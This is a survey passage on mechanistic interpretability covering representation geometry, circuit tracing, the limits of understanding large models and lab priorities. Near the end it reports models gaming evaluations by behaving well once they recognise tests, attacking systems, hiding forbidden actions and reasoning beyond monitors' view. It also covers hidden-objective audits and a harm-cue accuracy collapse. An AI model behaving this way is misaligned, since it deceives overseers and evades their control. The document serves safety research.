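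Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that Llama 3.1 8B works out dates by addition rather than by rotating the circle of months. Asked for the month six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. They located the subspaces that hold the sum around layer 18 and copied their contents between prompts. Copying from "6+8=" into a question about months tended to produce "February". Copying from the question about August into an addition problem tended to produce 14, or sometimes 114. When the model wrongly answered questions such as which month is twenty months after October, the copied sum was still correct in 63% of cases. They had trained the subspaces for each task separately, so that training can't easily explain the transfer between tasks.

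The two studies are compatible. The model can use the circle to identify the question's starting month, even if it does the addition in another format.

### A ring or seven separate points

Engels and colleagues also reported that "very early on Monday" lies closer to Sunday on the circle and "very late on Monday" closer to Tuesday, which suggests that points between two days represent times in between. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested this in Llama 3.1 8B in *Spokes, not a Ring* and found the same shifts. However, clock times moved a day by at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size.

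They also gave the model prompts like "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and steered the activation for the day halfway along the ring to a neighbouring day. This changed the predicted time by about a minute. Steering equally far along a time-of-day direction outside the plane of the ring made the predicted time up to 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later. When the prompt was uncertain about the day, as in "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", the activation mostly stayed at the angle of one of the two days and moved towards the centre, rather than moving between them along the ring.

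Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model has seven separate states arranged in a circle. Weekdays are a favourable case for this conclusion because there are only seven of them. The researchers leave continuous concepts, such as colour, to future work.

### Numbers and character counts

Numbers combine a line with several circles. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, modelled the activation for a number a as

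h ≈ C × [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100]

where C is a fitted matrix that turns these nine values into a full activation. The line and any one of the circles together form a helix. To add two numbers, a model can add their angles on each circle. For 37 + 25, this gives:

| Period T | Angle of 37 | Angle of 25 | Sum of the angles | What it indicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 180° | 180° | 0° | The answer is even |
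| 5 | 144° | 0° | 144° | Dividing by 5 leaves 2 |
| 10 | 252° | 180° | 72° | The last digit is 2 |
| 100 | 133.2° | 90° | 223.2° | The answer is 62 |

The shorter periods protect against small errors in the activations. On the last circle, 62 and 63 are only 3.6° apart, but on the circle for T = 2 they are opposite each other. The last circle would be enough if the activations were exact.

Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the formula on GPT-J by replacing the activation for one number in a sum with the fitted helix for another. This raised the score of the new answer by 7.2, compared with 8.3 for copying the whole activation. A fit with nine principal components raised it by 6.1, and a polynomial with the same number of terms raised it by 3.1. But on multiplication by 1.5, the principal components did better than the helix (6.7 against 5.2), so the activations probably also contain other information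 about numbers.

Feucht and colleagues found that Llama uses the same periods for months, weekdays and hours, even though none of these repeats every ten steps. Removing 28 neurons in layer 18 cut Llama's accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%. These neurons fall into groups, and each group writes to the circle for one period. Other curved representations may exist for less practical purposes. For example, Lee and colleagues list a study that found the chemical elements arranged in a spiral in Llama 3 70B.

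A model can represent a count along a curve even when a linear probe predicts that count almost perfectly. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku places line breaks in fixed-width text. A linear probe predicted the number of characters so far in the line with an R² of 0.985. But the average activations for counts from 1 to 150 lay along a twisting curve, and capturing 95% of their variance took six dimensions.

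Removing those six dimensions harmed the model's predictions mainly where a line break came next. The researchers also gave the model a line with no room for the next word, "aluminum". Replacing the values in the six dimensions with the average values for other counts changed whether the model broke the line there.

They give two reasons why one dimension would not be enough. First, to detect the end of a line, an attention head has to compare the character count with the line width using a dot product. If both were single numbers, the dot product would be their product, which would keep growing with the count instead of peaking near the end of the line. With a curve, the head can rotate the counts so that each one aligns with a slightly larger line width. Second, larger counts would be hard to tell apart in one dimension. If 150 counts were evenly spaced along a ray, the last vector would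 be 150 times as long as the first, and normalization would crowd the larger counts together. A curve keeps the vectors at similar lengths but still far enough apart to distinguish.

### Position stored as magnitude

Circles and curves still fit into a few dimensions that researchers can isolate. *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás, Manning and colleagues, 2024) describes an encoding that does not. The researchers trained gated recurrent networks, which read a text one token at a time and keep a single running vector, to repeat lists of up to nine symbols. The smallest networks multiplied each symbol's vector by a scale that depended on the symbol's position in the list. The researchers call this an onion representation because the positions form layers of different sizes.

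Decimal notation works in a similar way. The list 2, 1, 7 can be stored as

2 × 1 + 1 × 0.1 + 7 × 0.01 = 2.17

Suppose a code stores three digits as one number, such as 2.17. Changing the middle digit from 1 to 5 always adds 0.4, whatever the other digits are, so the code has constant displacements. But a weighted sum cannot recover the middle digit, because the 2 has to be removed first.

The researchers tried to change individual symbols in the stored list, either by replacing a separate subspace for each position or by adding a difference at the right scale:

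| Size of the hidden vector | Success with separate subspaces | Success with scaled differences |
|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0% | 83% |
| 64 | 0% | 87% |
| 512 | 91% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 94% |

This is a clear counterexample to the strong form of the linear representation hypothesis, that networks represent all features as directions. It may have little bearing on transformers, though. The larger recurrent networks had room for separate subspaces and used them, and large language models are wider still. A transformer can also use attention to look up earlier tokens, so it has less need to pack a whole list into one vector. Normalization preserves the relative sizes of a vector's parts, but a part stored at a hundredth of the usual scale could easily be lost in interference from other features.

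### Subspaces, curves and local directions

Defenders of the hypothesis can accept the circles and curves by replacing "direction" with "subspace". Engels and colleagues call their circles linear in the sense that each lies within a few dimensions. Gupta and colleagues found some support for this in ordinary web text. Changing the preceding text moved the representations of all seven days by about the same vector and left the circle mostly intact, as expected if the day contributed its own two-dimensional part to a sum.

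Knowing that a concept lies in a subspace is much less informative than knowing its direction. A direction puts the concept's values in order, and experimenters can add it to the activations to get more of the concept. In a plane, the values could form a circle, a spiral or seven unordered points. A claim that a concept lies in a subspace must also limit the number of dimensions, because every possible shape fits inside the whole residual stream.

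Steering also becomes harder. The midpoint of the straight line from Monday to Thursday is (0.05, 0.22), which is near the centre of the circle and far from every day. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) therefore steer along the curve, and describe the task as "finding the right geometry" instead of the right direction. Their results for weekdays changed smoothly along the curve. Gupta and colleagues found that this smoothness depends on steering close to the output. When they steered at layer 2 instead of layer 28, the model's predictions changed little near each day and jumped between days.

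Such concepts can also be treated as locally linear, with the curve divided into many short stretches that each have their own direction. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) show in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* that a sparse autoencoder can represent a curve either this way or with a small group of features that together span all of it. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, ten features covered the character counts, with about two active at a time. One was active from roughly 35 to 55 characters and another from 45 to 65.

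This keeps the directions, but the list of features doesn't show that the ten belong together or what order they come in. Gurnee and colleagues call the resulting clutter a "complexity tax". The claim also rules out very little, since any smooth curve is nearly straight over a short enough stretch.

### Directions that change

The direction that represents a concept can change with the setting. Lampinen and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, tracked directions for properties such as factuality during a conversation. Information that a model represented as factual at the start could be represented as non-factual by the end, and vice versa. This happened mainly to information that the conversation was about, while the representation of general facts usually stayed the same. Steering along the same direction could also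 have very different effects at different points in a conversation.

One possible explanation is that the direction represents what is true within the conversation, which can change when the model plays a role, for example. The direction would then be stable but mislabeled, which would be just as much of a problem for anyone using it to detect falsehoods.

Directions can also change from layer to layer. Yang and colleagues found that when a model is told to lie, its truth direction starts out almost parallel to the one it has when answering honestly, is perpendicular to it in the middle layers, and ends up nearly reversed. The same happened when the model was told to agree with a user's wrong opinion. The effect isn't specific to truth, since it also happened to the left-to-right direction when the model had to describe a scene from another person's viewpoint.

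Two fixed directions could produce the same pattern. As an invented example, let the first coordinate stand for whether a statement is true and the second for whether the model is about to answer "true". When the model lies, the second coordinate has the opposite sign. Suppose that later layers weaken the first coordinate and strengthen the second:

| Layers | Difference between true and false, honest | Difference between true and false, lying | Cosine |
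|---|---|---|---|
| Early | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Middle | (1, 1) | (1, −1) | 0 |
| Late | (0.2, 1) | (0.2, −1) | −0.92 |

Both concepts keep fixed directions here, but the difference in means mixes them in proportions that change with depth, as it mixed truth with association in the earlier example about negated statements. This kind of explanation would also fit the finding that the outputs of neurons keep roughly the same meaning in most layers.

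Yang and colleagues tested for a causal link by copying the average outputs of attention heads from lying runs into honest ones. A few heads in the middle layers accounted for most of the change in the answers, and copying their outputs also made the truth direction rotate. The researchers take this as evidence that the lying and the rotation have a common cause, but don't claim that one causes the other.

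Further training can also change a concept's direction. Nabi compared Qwen3-0.6B with a version that had been through reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. The two models' difference-in-means directions between reasoning problems and factual questions had an average cosine of 0.45, an angle of about 63°. Newly trained probes still separated the two kinds of question perfectly. The evidence comes from 400 examples and one small model, and the wording of the questions is nearly enough to tell the two kinds apart, but it shows that information can survive training while its direction changes. Developers would therefore need to check a monitor built on a fixed direction after every round of training.

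If a claim about a direction is limited to a particular model, layer and set of texts, as Lee and colleagues recommend, none of these changes is a counterexample. But people who monitor or steer a model want directions that keep working in conversations they haven't tested, and the narrower claim doesn't cover those conversations.

### Who did what to whom

A plain sum of word vectors is the same for "The dog bit the man" and "The man bit the dog". The tensor product scheme described earlier distinguishes them because it makes a table of products for each word and its role, then adds the tables.

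For example, let "dog" be (1, 0) and "man" be (0, 1), and let the subject role be (1, 0) and the object role (1, 1). Leaving out the verb, the tables for the two sentences are:

| Sentence | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| The dog bit the man | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| The man bit the dog | (1, 1) | (1, 0) |

To find the subject, we take the dot product of each row with (1, −1), a vector chosen so that its dot product is 1 with the subject role and 0 with the object role. The first table gives (1, 0), which is "dog", and the second gives (0, 1), which is "man". Taking the dot product of each row with (0, 1) instead gives the object.

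Every step of this reading is linear, which would explain why ordinary probes can recover who did what. Zhang and McCoy also built probes and sparse autoencoders directly from the fitted word and role vectors, and these worked about as well as trained ones. They then used the vectors to calculate how an activation should change when the subject of a sentence changes from "actor" to "linguist". Inserting the calculated activations into OLMo 2 13B had almost exactly the same effects as inserting real ones. But all the sentences again had one simple form, whereas real text has nested clauses and unclear roles, which a model may handle differently.

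The scheme is still a sum of vectors, so someone defending fixed directions can assign a separate direction to every combination of word and role. As noted earlier, the resulting long list hides what the combinations have in common. The test sentences, with 77 occupations in two roles and five verbs, need only 159 directions, but 50,000 words in ten roles would need 500,000, even without nesting.

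### Categories and subcategories

A sum of separate directions also doesn't express that every eagle is a bird and every bird an animal. Xiong (2026), in *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models*, treats categories as regions instead. Each attribute m, such as having feathers, has a direction d_m and a threshold τ_m, and an activation h has the attribute if

h · d_m ≥ τ_m

A category is the region where all of its attributes apply. Suppose the first coordinate measures feathers and the second measures hunting, both with a threshold of 0.5. A robin at (0.9, 0.1) and an eagle at (0.8, 0.9) both count as feathered, but only the eagle counts as a hunter. Adding a condition never enlarges a region, so the region for feathered hunters lies inside the region for feathered animals. Categories ordered by inclusion form a lattice, in which any two have a most specific category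 that contains both and a most general category contained in both.

Xiong tested this with categories from WordNet, a database of word meanings, and attributes listed by GPT-4o. The task was to use the attribute scores to predict which categories include which others. On animals, Llama 3.1 8B's vectors gave an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 77%. Random directions gave 47%, and a simpler method based on averages gave 67%. The scores were 68% for events and 70% for mental concepts.

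The results for combinations are less convincing. For the overlap of "dog" and "wolf", the highest-ranked words were "dog", "hound", "puppy" and "terrier", none of which is a kind of wolf. The experiments also didn't intervene on the model. They show that its vectors contain much of the information needed to rebuild a hierarchy, but not that the model uses such regions when it reasons about categories.

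In the lattice proposal, attributes have directions but categories such as "bird" do not, so one can't measure how strongly an activation represents "bird" with a single dot product. To steer a model towards "bird", one would have to push the activation past several thresholds at once, and someone would first have to supply the list of attributes.

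## Why no large model is fully understood

A complete and correct list of a model's directions, circles and regions would still not explain how the model gets from a prompt to an answer. People mean at least three things by understanding a model, and they often disagree because they have different ones in mind:

- Naming: knowing what a part of the model, such as a neuron or a direction, represents.
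- Explaining: knowing which parts produce one particular behaviour and how, and having tested this by changing those parts.
- Predicting: knowing the model well enough to forecast its behaviour on inputs that nobody has tried, or to rule some behaviours out.

By December 2026, researchers could name many internal parts of large models and explain some of the models' behaviours, but they could not predict any large model's behaviour in general from those parts.

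### Naming, explaining and predicting

Naming a model's parts is not enough to explain it, because parts with similar names can have different functions. The two features for green described earlier are one example. Goel and colleagues give another, for the prompt "What is the color of a sapphire?" Judging by the words they favoured, three active features all seemed to stand for blue. On closer inspection, one appeared to represent colour in general, one represented red, green and blue as a group, and one represented naming the colour blue. Only suppressing the last one changed the answer, from "blue" to "red".

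An explanation of this answer would not predict what the model does with sapphires in a poem, or in a prompt written to confuse it. Developers could try many such prompts, but testing is a poor way to rule out rare failures. If a failure has probability p on each prompt, the probability of no failures in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. This drops below 5% once p exceeds about 3/n. A million tests without a failure therefore suggest a failure rate below about 3 in a million, which could still mean about 3,000 failures in a billion requests. The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use, but people trying to break a model search for prompts unlike those tested.

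A good enough account of a model's mechanism could in principle rule out a failure that no test had found. As testingthewaters points out, this was part of the original case for mechanistic interpretability. In 2021, Elhage and colleagues hoped the field would help people anticipate safety problems, including those of future models.

### The size of GPT-3

The sizes of most leading models are secret, but OpenAI published those of GPT-3 in 2020. The largest version has 175 billion parameters, 96 layers and a width of 12,288, and it reads up to 2,048 tokens at once. The other quantities follow from these and from its 96 attention heads per layer:

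| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 96 × 4 × 12,288 | 4.7 million |
| Attention heads | 96 × 96 | 9,216 |
| Residual-stream numbers for one full prompt | 2,048 × 96 × 12,288 | 2.4 billion |
| Neuron activations for one full prompt | 2,048 × 4.7 million | 9.7 billion |
| Attention weights for one full prompt | 9,216 × 2,048 × 2,049 / 2 | up to 19 billion |

The residual-stream figure counts one vector per token after each layer. The last figure is an upper limit because some of GPT-3's layers attend only to nearby tokens. GPT-3's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens allows about 10⁹⁶²⁸ different full-length prompts, and each produces its own set of activations.

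A system can have a very large number of parts and still be understood. A litre of air contains far more molecules than GPT-3 has parameters, yet a short equation predicts its pressure well because the molecules are interchangeable. A language model's neurons have different functions, and nobody knows how much of the model's detail a short description could replace.

### From labels to interactions

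Labelling every neuron used to look hopeless. At ten minutes per neuron, one person would need about 390 working years to label GPT-3's 4.7 million neurons. Shallow Review's *Reverse engineering*, part of a survey of AI safety research, estimates that only 100–200 people reverse-engineer networks full-time. Language models can now write the labels, as they did for the Qwen neurons described earlier. At 10 cents per label, labelling all of GPT-3's neurons would cost about $470,000, which a large AI company can easily afford.

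Interactions between neurons are harder to describe because there are many more of them. GPT-3 has about 11 trillion pairs of neurons in which one is in an earlier layer than the other. At 10 cents each, descriptions of all the pairs would cost $1.1 trillion. The neurons in most pairs hardly affect each other on any given text, so nobody would need all the descriptions. But inneratom-ai found that keeping the loss of Google's Gemma 3 27B nearly unchanged takes about 286,000 active neurons per token, which still form about 40 billion pairs.

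The direct connection between two neurons is easy to calculate. Leaving out normalization, neuron i changes the input of a later neuron j at the same token by

aᵢ (oᵢ · rⱼ)

where aᵢ is the activation of neuron i, oᵢ is the vector it adds to the residual stream and rⱼ is the vector with which neuron j reads the stream. Whether this change matters depends on the text. It has no effect if neuron i is inactive, or if neuron j stays below its threshold anyway. Neuron i can also affect neurons at later tokens through any of thousands of attention heads, and those heads attend to different places in different texts.

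Testing neurons one at a time can miss an interaction. Suppose an output equals the larger of two neurons' activations, and both are 3. Switching off either neuron leaves the output at 3, so each test suggests the neuron is irrelevant. Switching off both reduces the output to 0. Testing every combination would avoid the mistake, but a circuit of 200 neurons has 2²⁰⁰, or about 10⁶⁰, combinations. Google DeepMind lists this kind of compensation, which researchers call self-repair, among the main obstacles to reverse-engineering a whole model.

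### Circuit tracing

Circuit tracing is an attempt to build an explanation from named features. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) described the method in *Circuit Tracing*. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied it to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*.

The researchers first train a cross-layer transcoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but learns to reproduce the outputs of the model's feed-forward layers rather than its own input. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the feed-forward output of that layer and all later ones. The researchers then replace the feed-forward layers with the transcoder, keep the model's attention heads, and call the result a replacement model.

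This replacement model is a rough copy. For a research model with 18 layers, the best one gave the same most likely next token as the original in only half of a varied set of texts. To study a particular prompt, the researchers therefore adjust the copy in two ways. They fix the attention weights and normalization divisors at the values the original computed for that prompt. They also add an error term at every layer and token, equal to the true feed-forward output minus the transcoder's version. The adjusted copy gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. The outputs would match however bad the transcoder was, so the match is not evidence that the features are right.

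With the attention weights and divisors fixed, features affect one another only through sums and multiplications by constants. The input to any feature is then an exact sum:

input = Σ (activation of a source × its connection weight) + contributions of error terms + a constant

The sources are features in earlier layers and the embeddings of the prompt's tokens. An attribution graph shows the sources, the error terms and the possible next tokens as points, and the contributions as arrows between them. The full graph is too large to read, so a program removes the points that have little influence on the output, and researchers group similar features by hand.

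One of the prompts was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completed with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and the word "capital" activated features that promote saying the name of a capital. These and the Texas features together activated features that promote "Austin". A direct path also led from Dallas to "Austin", so the model seems to combine two steps of reasoning with a plain association.

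Some invented numbers show how to read the arrows that lead to one such "say Austin" feature:

| Source | Activation | Connection weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Texas" | 2 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| "say a capital" | 1.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| "Dallas" | 3 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Error terms | | | 0.9 |
| Total | | | 3.0 |

Texas is the largest named cause, but 30% of the input comes from error terms, which the graph does not explain. If every feature on a three-step path received 70% of its input from named sources, only about 34% (0.7³) of the influence along the path could be traced from beginning to end.

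Because the graph describes the adjusted copy, the researchers tested it on the original model. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated California features taken from a similar prompt, the model output "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model represents the state as an intermediate step, but it doesn't show that the graph contains everything that contributed to the answer.

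Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues reported that the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from that quarter, so they show the method at its best. Even in these examples, the researchers thought they had found only a small part of the mechanism. At the time, a person needed a few hours to understand a graph, even for a prompt of a few dozen words. Researchers can also test the method on a mechanism they already know, as in Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*.

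Fixing the attention weights leaves out another part of the explanation. A graph can show that information about Texas moved from the token "Dallas" to the end of the prompt, but not why a head attended to "Dallas". For some behaviours, where a head attends is the most important step.

Goel and colleagues studied such a behaviour in an update from November 2025. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered all 129 of their questions, which had two options each. Then they began each prompt with a sentence suggesting that the user would do something harmful with the answer. Accuracy fell to 48.1%, about what guessing would give. The score alone doesn't show whether the model had lost track of the right answer or was withholding it.

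If a head's query and key are both sums of features, the attention score is a sum over all pairs of one query feature and one key feature:

score = Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢ yⱼ (qᵢ · kⱼ) / √(width of the key)

Here xᵢ and yⱼ are the strengths of the features at the two tokens, and qᵢ and kⱼ are the feature directions after multiplication by the head's query and key matrices. Some pairs raise the score and others lower it. Goel and colleagues found that refusal features in the query and harm-detection features in the key together lowered the heads' attention to the correct answer. Suppressing a single refusal feature brought accuracy back to 93%.

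The model therefore still had the information it needed, but the harmful context had kept the heads from using it. This explanation is fuller than most attribution graphs provide, because it includes the reason for the attention pattern and a repair that works, but it covers only one kind of question in one model. The formula shows why researchers can't easily do the same for everything a model does. With 100 active features at each token, every attention score is a sum of 10,000 terms, and one head computes about 500,000 scores for a text of 1,000 tokens.

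### Obstacles to a complete account

Every method leaves some of the model's activity unexplained. Sparse autoencoders have reconstruction errors, and attribution graphs have error terms. Google DeepMind sees no sign that the errors of learned dictionaries will go away. Small errors could add up over many layers, and the replacement model's 50% agreement suggests that they do. If each of 96 layers lost 5% of the relevant information and the losses multiplied, less than 1% would be left at the end, though this overstates the loss because the residual stream also carries earlier information forward unchanged. A small unexplained part can still be important. For example, a mechanism that makes a model misbehave after one rare phrase would contribute almost nothing to an average error.

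An explanation may also hold only for the texts on which researchers tested it. Arora and colleagues' circuit for subject-verb agreement passed its tests on four kinds of sentences, and the truth directions described earlier failed when statements involved counting or when the model agreed with a user's mistake. Researchers can test more texts, but no finite set can represent every prompt someone might write. testingthewaters adds that outsiders can't tell how well results on open models apply to commercial models whose designs are secret.

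Nor is there an agreed way to measure how complete an explanation is. The common measures answer different questions:

| Measure | What a high score can conceal |
|---|---|
| Share of neurons or features with a good label | How the parts work together |
| Share of variance explained | Small errors in directions that later layers use |
| Prediction quality with the explanation in place of the original part | Failures on rare inputs |
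| Faithfulness of a circuit | Other behaviours of the same parts |
| Success at a practical task | Everything the task doesn't require |

Even two versions of the same measure can give very different results, as they did for OpenAI's largest sparse autoencoder for GPT-4. So a statement such as "we understand 90% of this model" has no fixed meaning until someone specifies the measure.

Finally, the models keep changing. Anthropic published its largest set of features for Claude 3 Sonnet in May 2024 and its circuits for Claude 3.5 Haiku in March 2025. By December 2026, its interpretability team was working on Claude Mythos 5.2. General findings, such as the existence of intermediate steps, can carry over to a new model, but researchers have to retrain the dictionaries and check each circuit again.

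An attribution graph explains the choice of one token, but a model working as an agent may write thousands of tokens, run programs and read their output, and each of its choices depends on the earlier ones. Google DeepMind gives models' growing dependence on sampling, long conversations and tools as another reason why complete reverse-engineering still seems a long way off.

One response is to build models that are easier to understand from the start. Bryon Aragam, a researcher at the University of Chicago, says in *Can We Break Open AI's Black Box?* that even the largest and deepest network can be built to be interpretable. Google DeepMind acknowledges some progress on such designs, but in December 2025 it saw no sign that they would become cheap enough for the most capable models.

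### The dispute over how much is known

Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published on October 15, 2026, brought this disagreement to a wide audience. Besides making claims about individual neurons, the essay proposes that researchers study a network's own neurons and circuits directly, with AI agents running experiments at scale, instead of first training a second network to translate it. Cammarata describes his improved version of the image classifier InceptionV1 as the first non-trivial network that he feels he mostly understands. For language models, he claims only that most neurons are now understandable and that the outlook for mechanistic interpretability is much better than he had feared.

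*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), which summarises reporting by *MIT Technology Review*, mentions one researcher who called the essay the most important AI paper of the year and three who were less favourable. Chris Potts of Stanford University thought it was little more than a hunch and left the hard problems as hard as before. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work, and objected that the essay would mislead the public about the state of the field. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it changed the overall picture much. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026), Nanda also objected that Cammarata was stretching the word "readable" too far.

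Potts helped create the steering benchmark AxBench and has replied to the field's critics in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*. His complaint is about how much this essay establishes, not about the field itself.

Cammarata's figure of about 90% and Hilton's of 0.01% could both be right, because they describe different things. Cammarata estimated how many neuron poles have one main job, which bears on labelling them, while Hilton was talking about the workings of the whole model. If researchers had correctly labelled 90% of GPT-3's neurons and knew how a million pairs of neurons interact, they would still understand only about 0.00001% of the 11 trillion pairs. Hilton's figure depends on the choice of unit as much as Cammarata's does, so it is better read as a judgement that almost everything remains to be done than as a measurement.

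Whether the low or the high number is more relevant depends on how much of a model's behaviour comes from combinations of neurons. Good labels would explain much of the model if each neuron mostly acts as its label suggests, but not if the important information is in the combinations. Cammarata acknowledges that this question is open and that some readers have taken his claims too far. The answer also matters commercially. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reported that OpenAI had discussed buying Goodfire or partnering with it, and that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

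### Changes of priority at Google DeepMind and Anthropic

In April 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that people are right to be concerned that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work". He hoped researchers would eventually be able to examine a model much as doctors scan a brain, and find tendencies to deceive or seek power. According to Longterm Wiki, Anthropic's nearer goal is for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Meeting this goal would not require full understanding, just as a doctor can detect many illnesses without knowing how every cell works. But a detector that works on known problems may miss new ones.

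Nanda had become more pessimistic by September 2025. "This idea that we could fully understand the model hasn't really panned out," he told Robert Wiblin of the podcast *80,000 Hours* in the interview *Neel Nanda on the Race to Read AI Minds*. He saw no realistic way to understand enough of a model's complications to give the firm guarantees that some people want. He also thought that interpretability had already produced useful results.

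On December 1, 2025, Nanda and seven colleagues announced that their team at Google DeepMind had given up complete reverse-engineering as its main aim. They were disappointed by the progress of such work, both their own and others'. They also thought that newer models, which sometimes cheat on tasks or recognize tests, offered better problems to study. Nanda began a talk the next day, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, with the case studies that had influenced this decision.

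The team now judges its work by proxy tasks, which are measurable tasks on current models that stand in for a more distant goal. One example is finding a hidden aim that others have trained into a model, and another is finding the smallest change to a prompt that stops the model from deceiving a user. A claim to understand something can also serve as a proxy task if it makes a prediction that could fail. The team regretted spending much of 2024 reducing the reconstruction errors of sparse autoencoders, because nobody knew how small the errors had to be or what smaller ones would make possible. It still counted ambitious reverse-engineering as one bet among several, but said it should have to show practical results like the others.

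Some readers thought this gave up too much. One commenter on Google DeepMind's post argued that important discoveries usually come from open-ended curiosity, and that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance what their theories would be useful for. Another replied that most progress comes from small improvements. A long-standing critic of mechanistic interpretability welcomed the change and wrote that the outcome had been foreseeable for years.

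*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects more specifically that interpretability research takes more resources than methods that look only at a model's inputs and outputs, but under the pragmatic approach has to compete with them on the same tasks. Work then survives if it does well on those tasks, whether or not it produces understanding. The essay argues that researchers should commit either to understanding the model or to improving the measured result. Google DeepMind would presumably answer that a task can itself test understanding. Such tasks work for questions with a known answer, such as what aim researchers implanted in a model, but they are harder to design for mechanisms that nobody has thought of.

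Anthropic's interpretability team described a similar change in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 3, 2026). The team had focused on the long-term aim of fully understanding a network's mechanisms, but over the previous year it had moved towards research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Its reasons differ somewhat from Google DeepMind's. Lindsey gives most weight to how urgently Anthropic needs the results, though he also reports that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proven difficult.

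Understanding models is urgent partly because reading what a model writes may become a less reliable way to monitor it. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Models have also done things that need investigating, including attacking real computer systems and trying to hide forbidden actions. Investigators want to know what the model represented when it acted, and its outputs may not reveal this.

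Lindsey's team still does basic research on how models process information and how training generalizes, but at several levels of description instead of only the smallest parts. Methods that translate activations into text have proved more tractable than compiling a complete list of mechanisms, and Anthropic now uses monitors based on them. The team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

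### What audits have gained from partial understanding

Google DeepMind opened its announcement with an example from Anthropic. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic ran its existing tests for misaligned behaviour and found that the rate had unexpectedly dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognizing tests, and behaved well when it recognized one. When researchers computed a direction for this recognition and subtracted it from the activations while the model ran, the rate rose to about 8%.

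The researchers had only a very incomplete account of how Sonnet 4.5 recognized tests, but they did not need a better one. The most effective direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and features from sparse autoencoders did no better. The 8% figure is less certain than the finding that 0% was misleading, because subtracting a vector can affect a model in other ways. Google DeepMind warns that it is difficult to verify that a change in behaviour comes from reduced awareness of the test rather than a side effect.

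Exercises with implanted aims provide a clearer standard, because the organizers know the right answer. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden aim and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded, using sparse autoencoders, conversations with the model and searches of its training data. The fourth team, which could talk to the model but had no access to its parameters or training data, failed. In the tests of natural language autoencoders described earlier, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that AI agents could sometimes find such an aim without access to the training data.

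Partial understanding is most useful in an audit when it gives investigators a suspicion they can check in another way, as when Anthropic found the training examples behind Claude Opus 4.6's answers in Russian. When auditors find nothing, the result is much harder to interpret. Unless they know how often their tools miss a hidden aim in that kind of model, they can't tell whether the model lacks one or they failed to find it.
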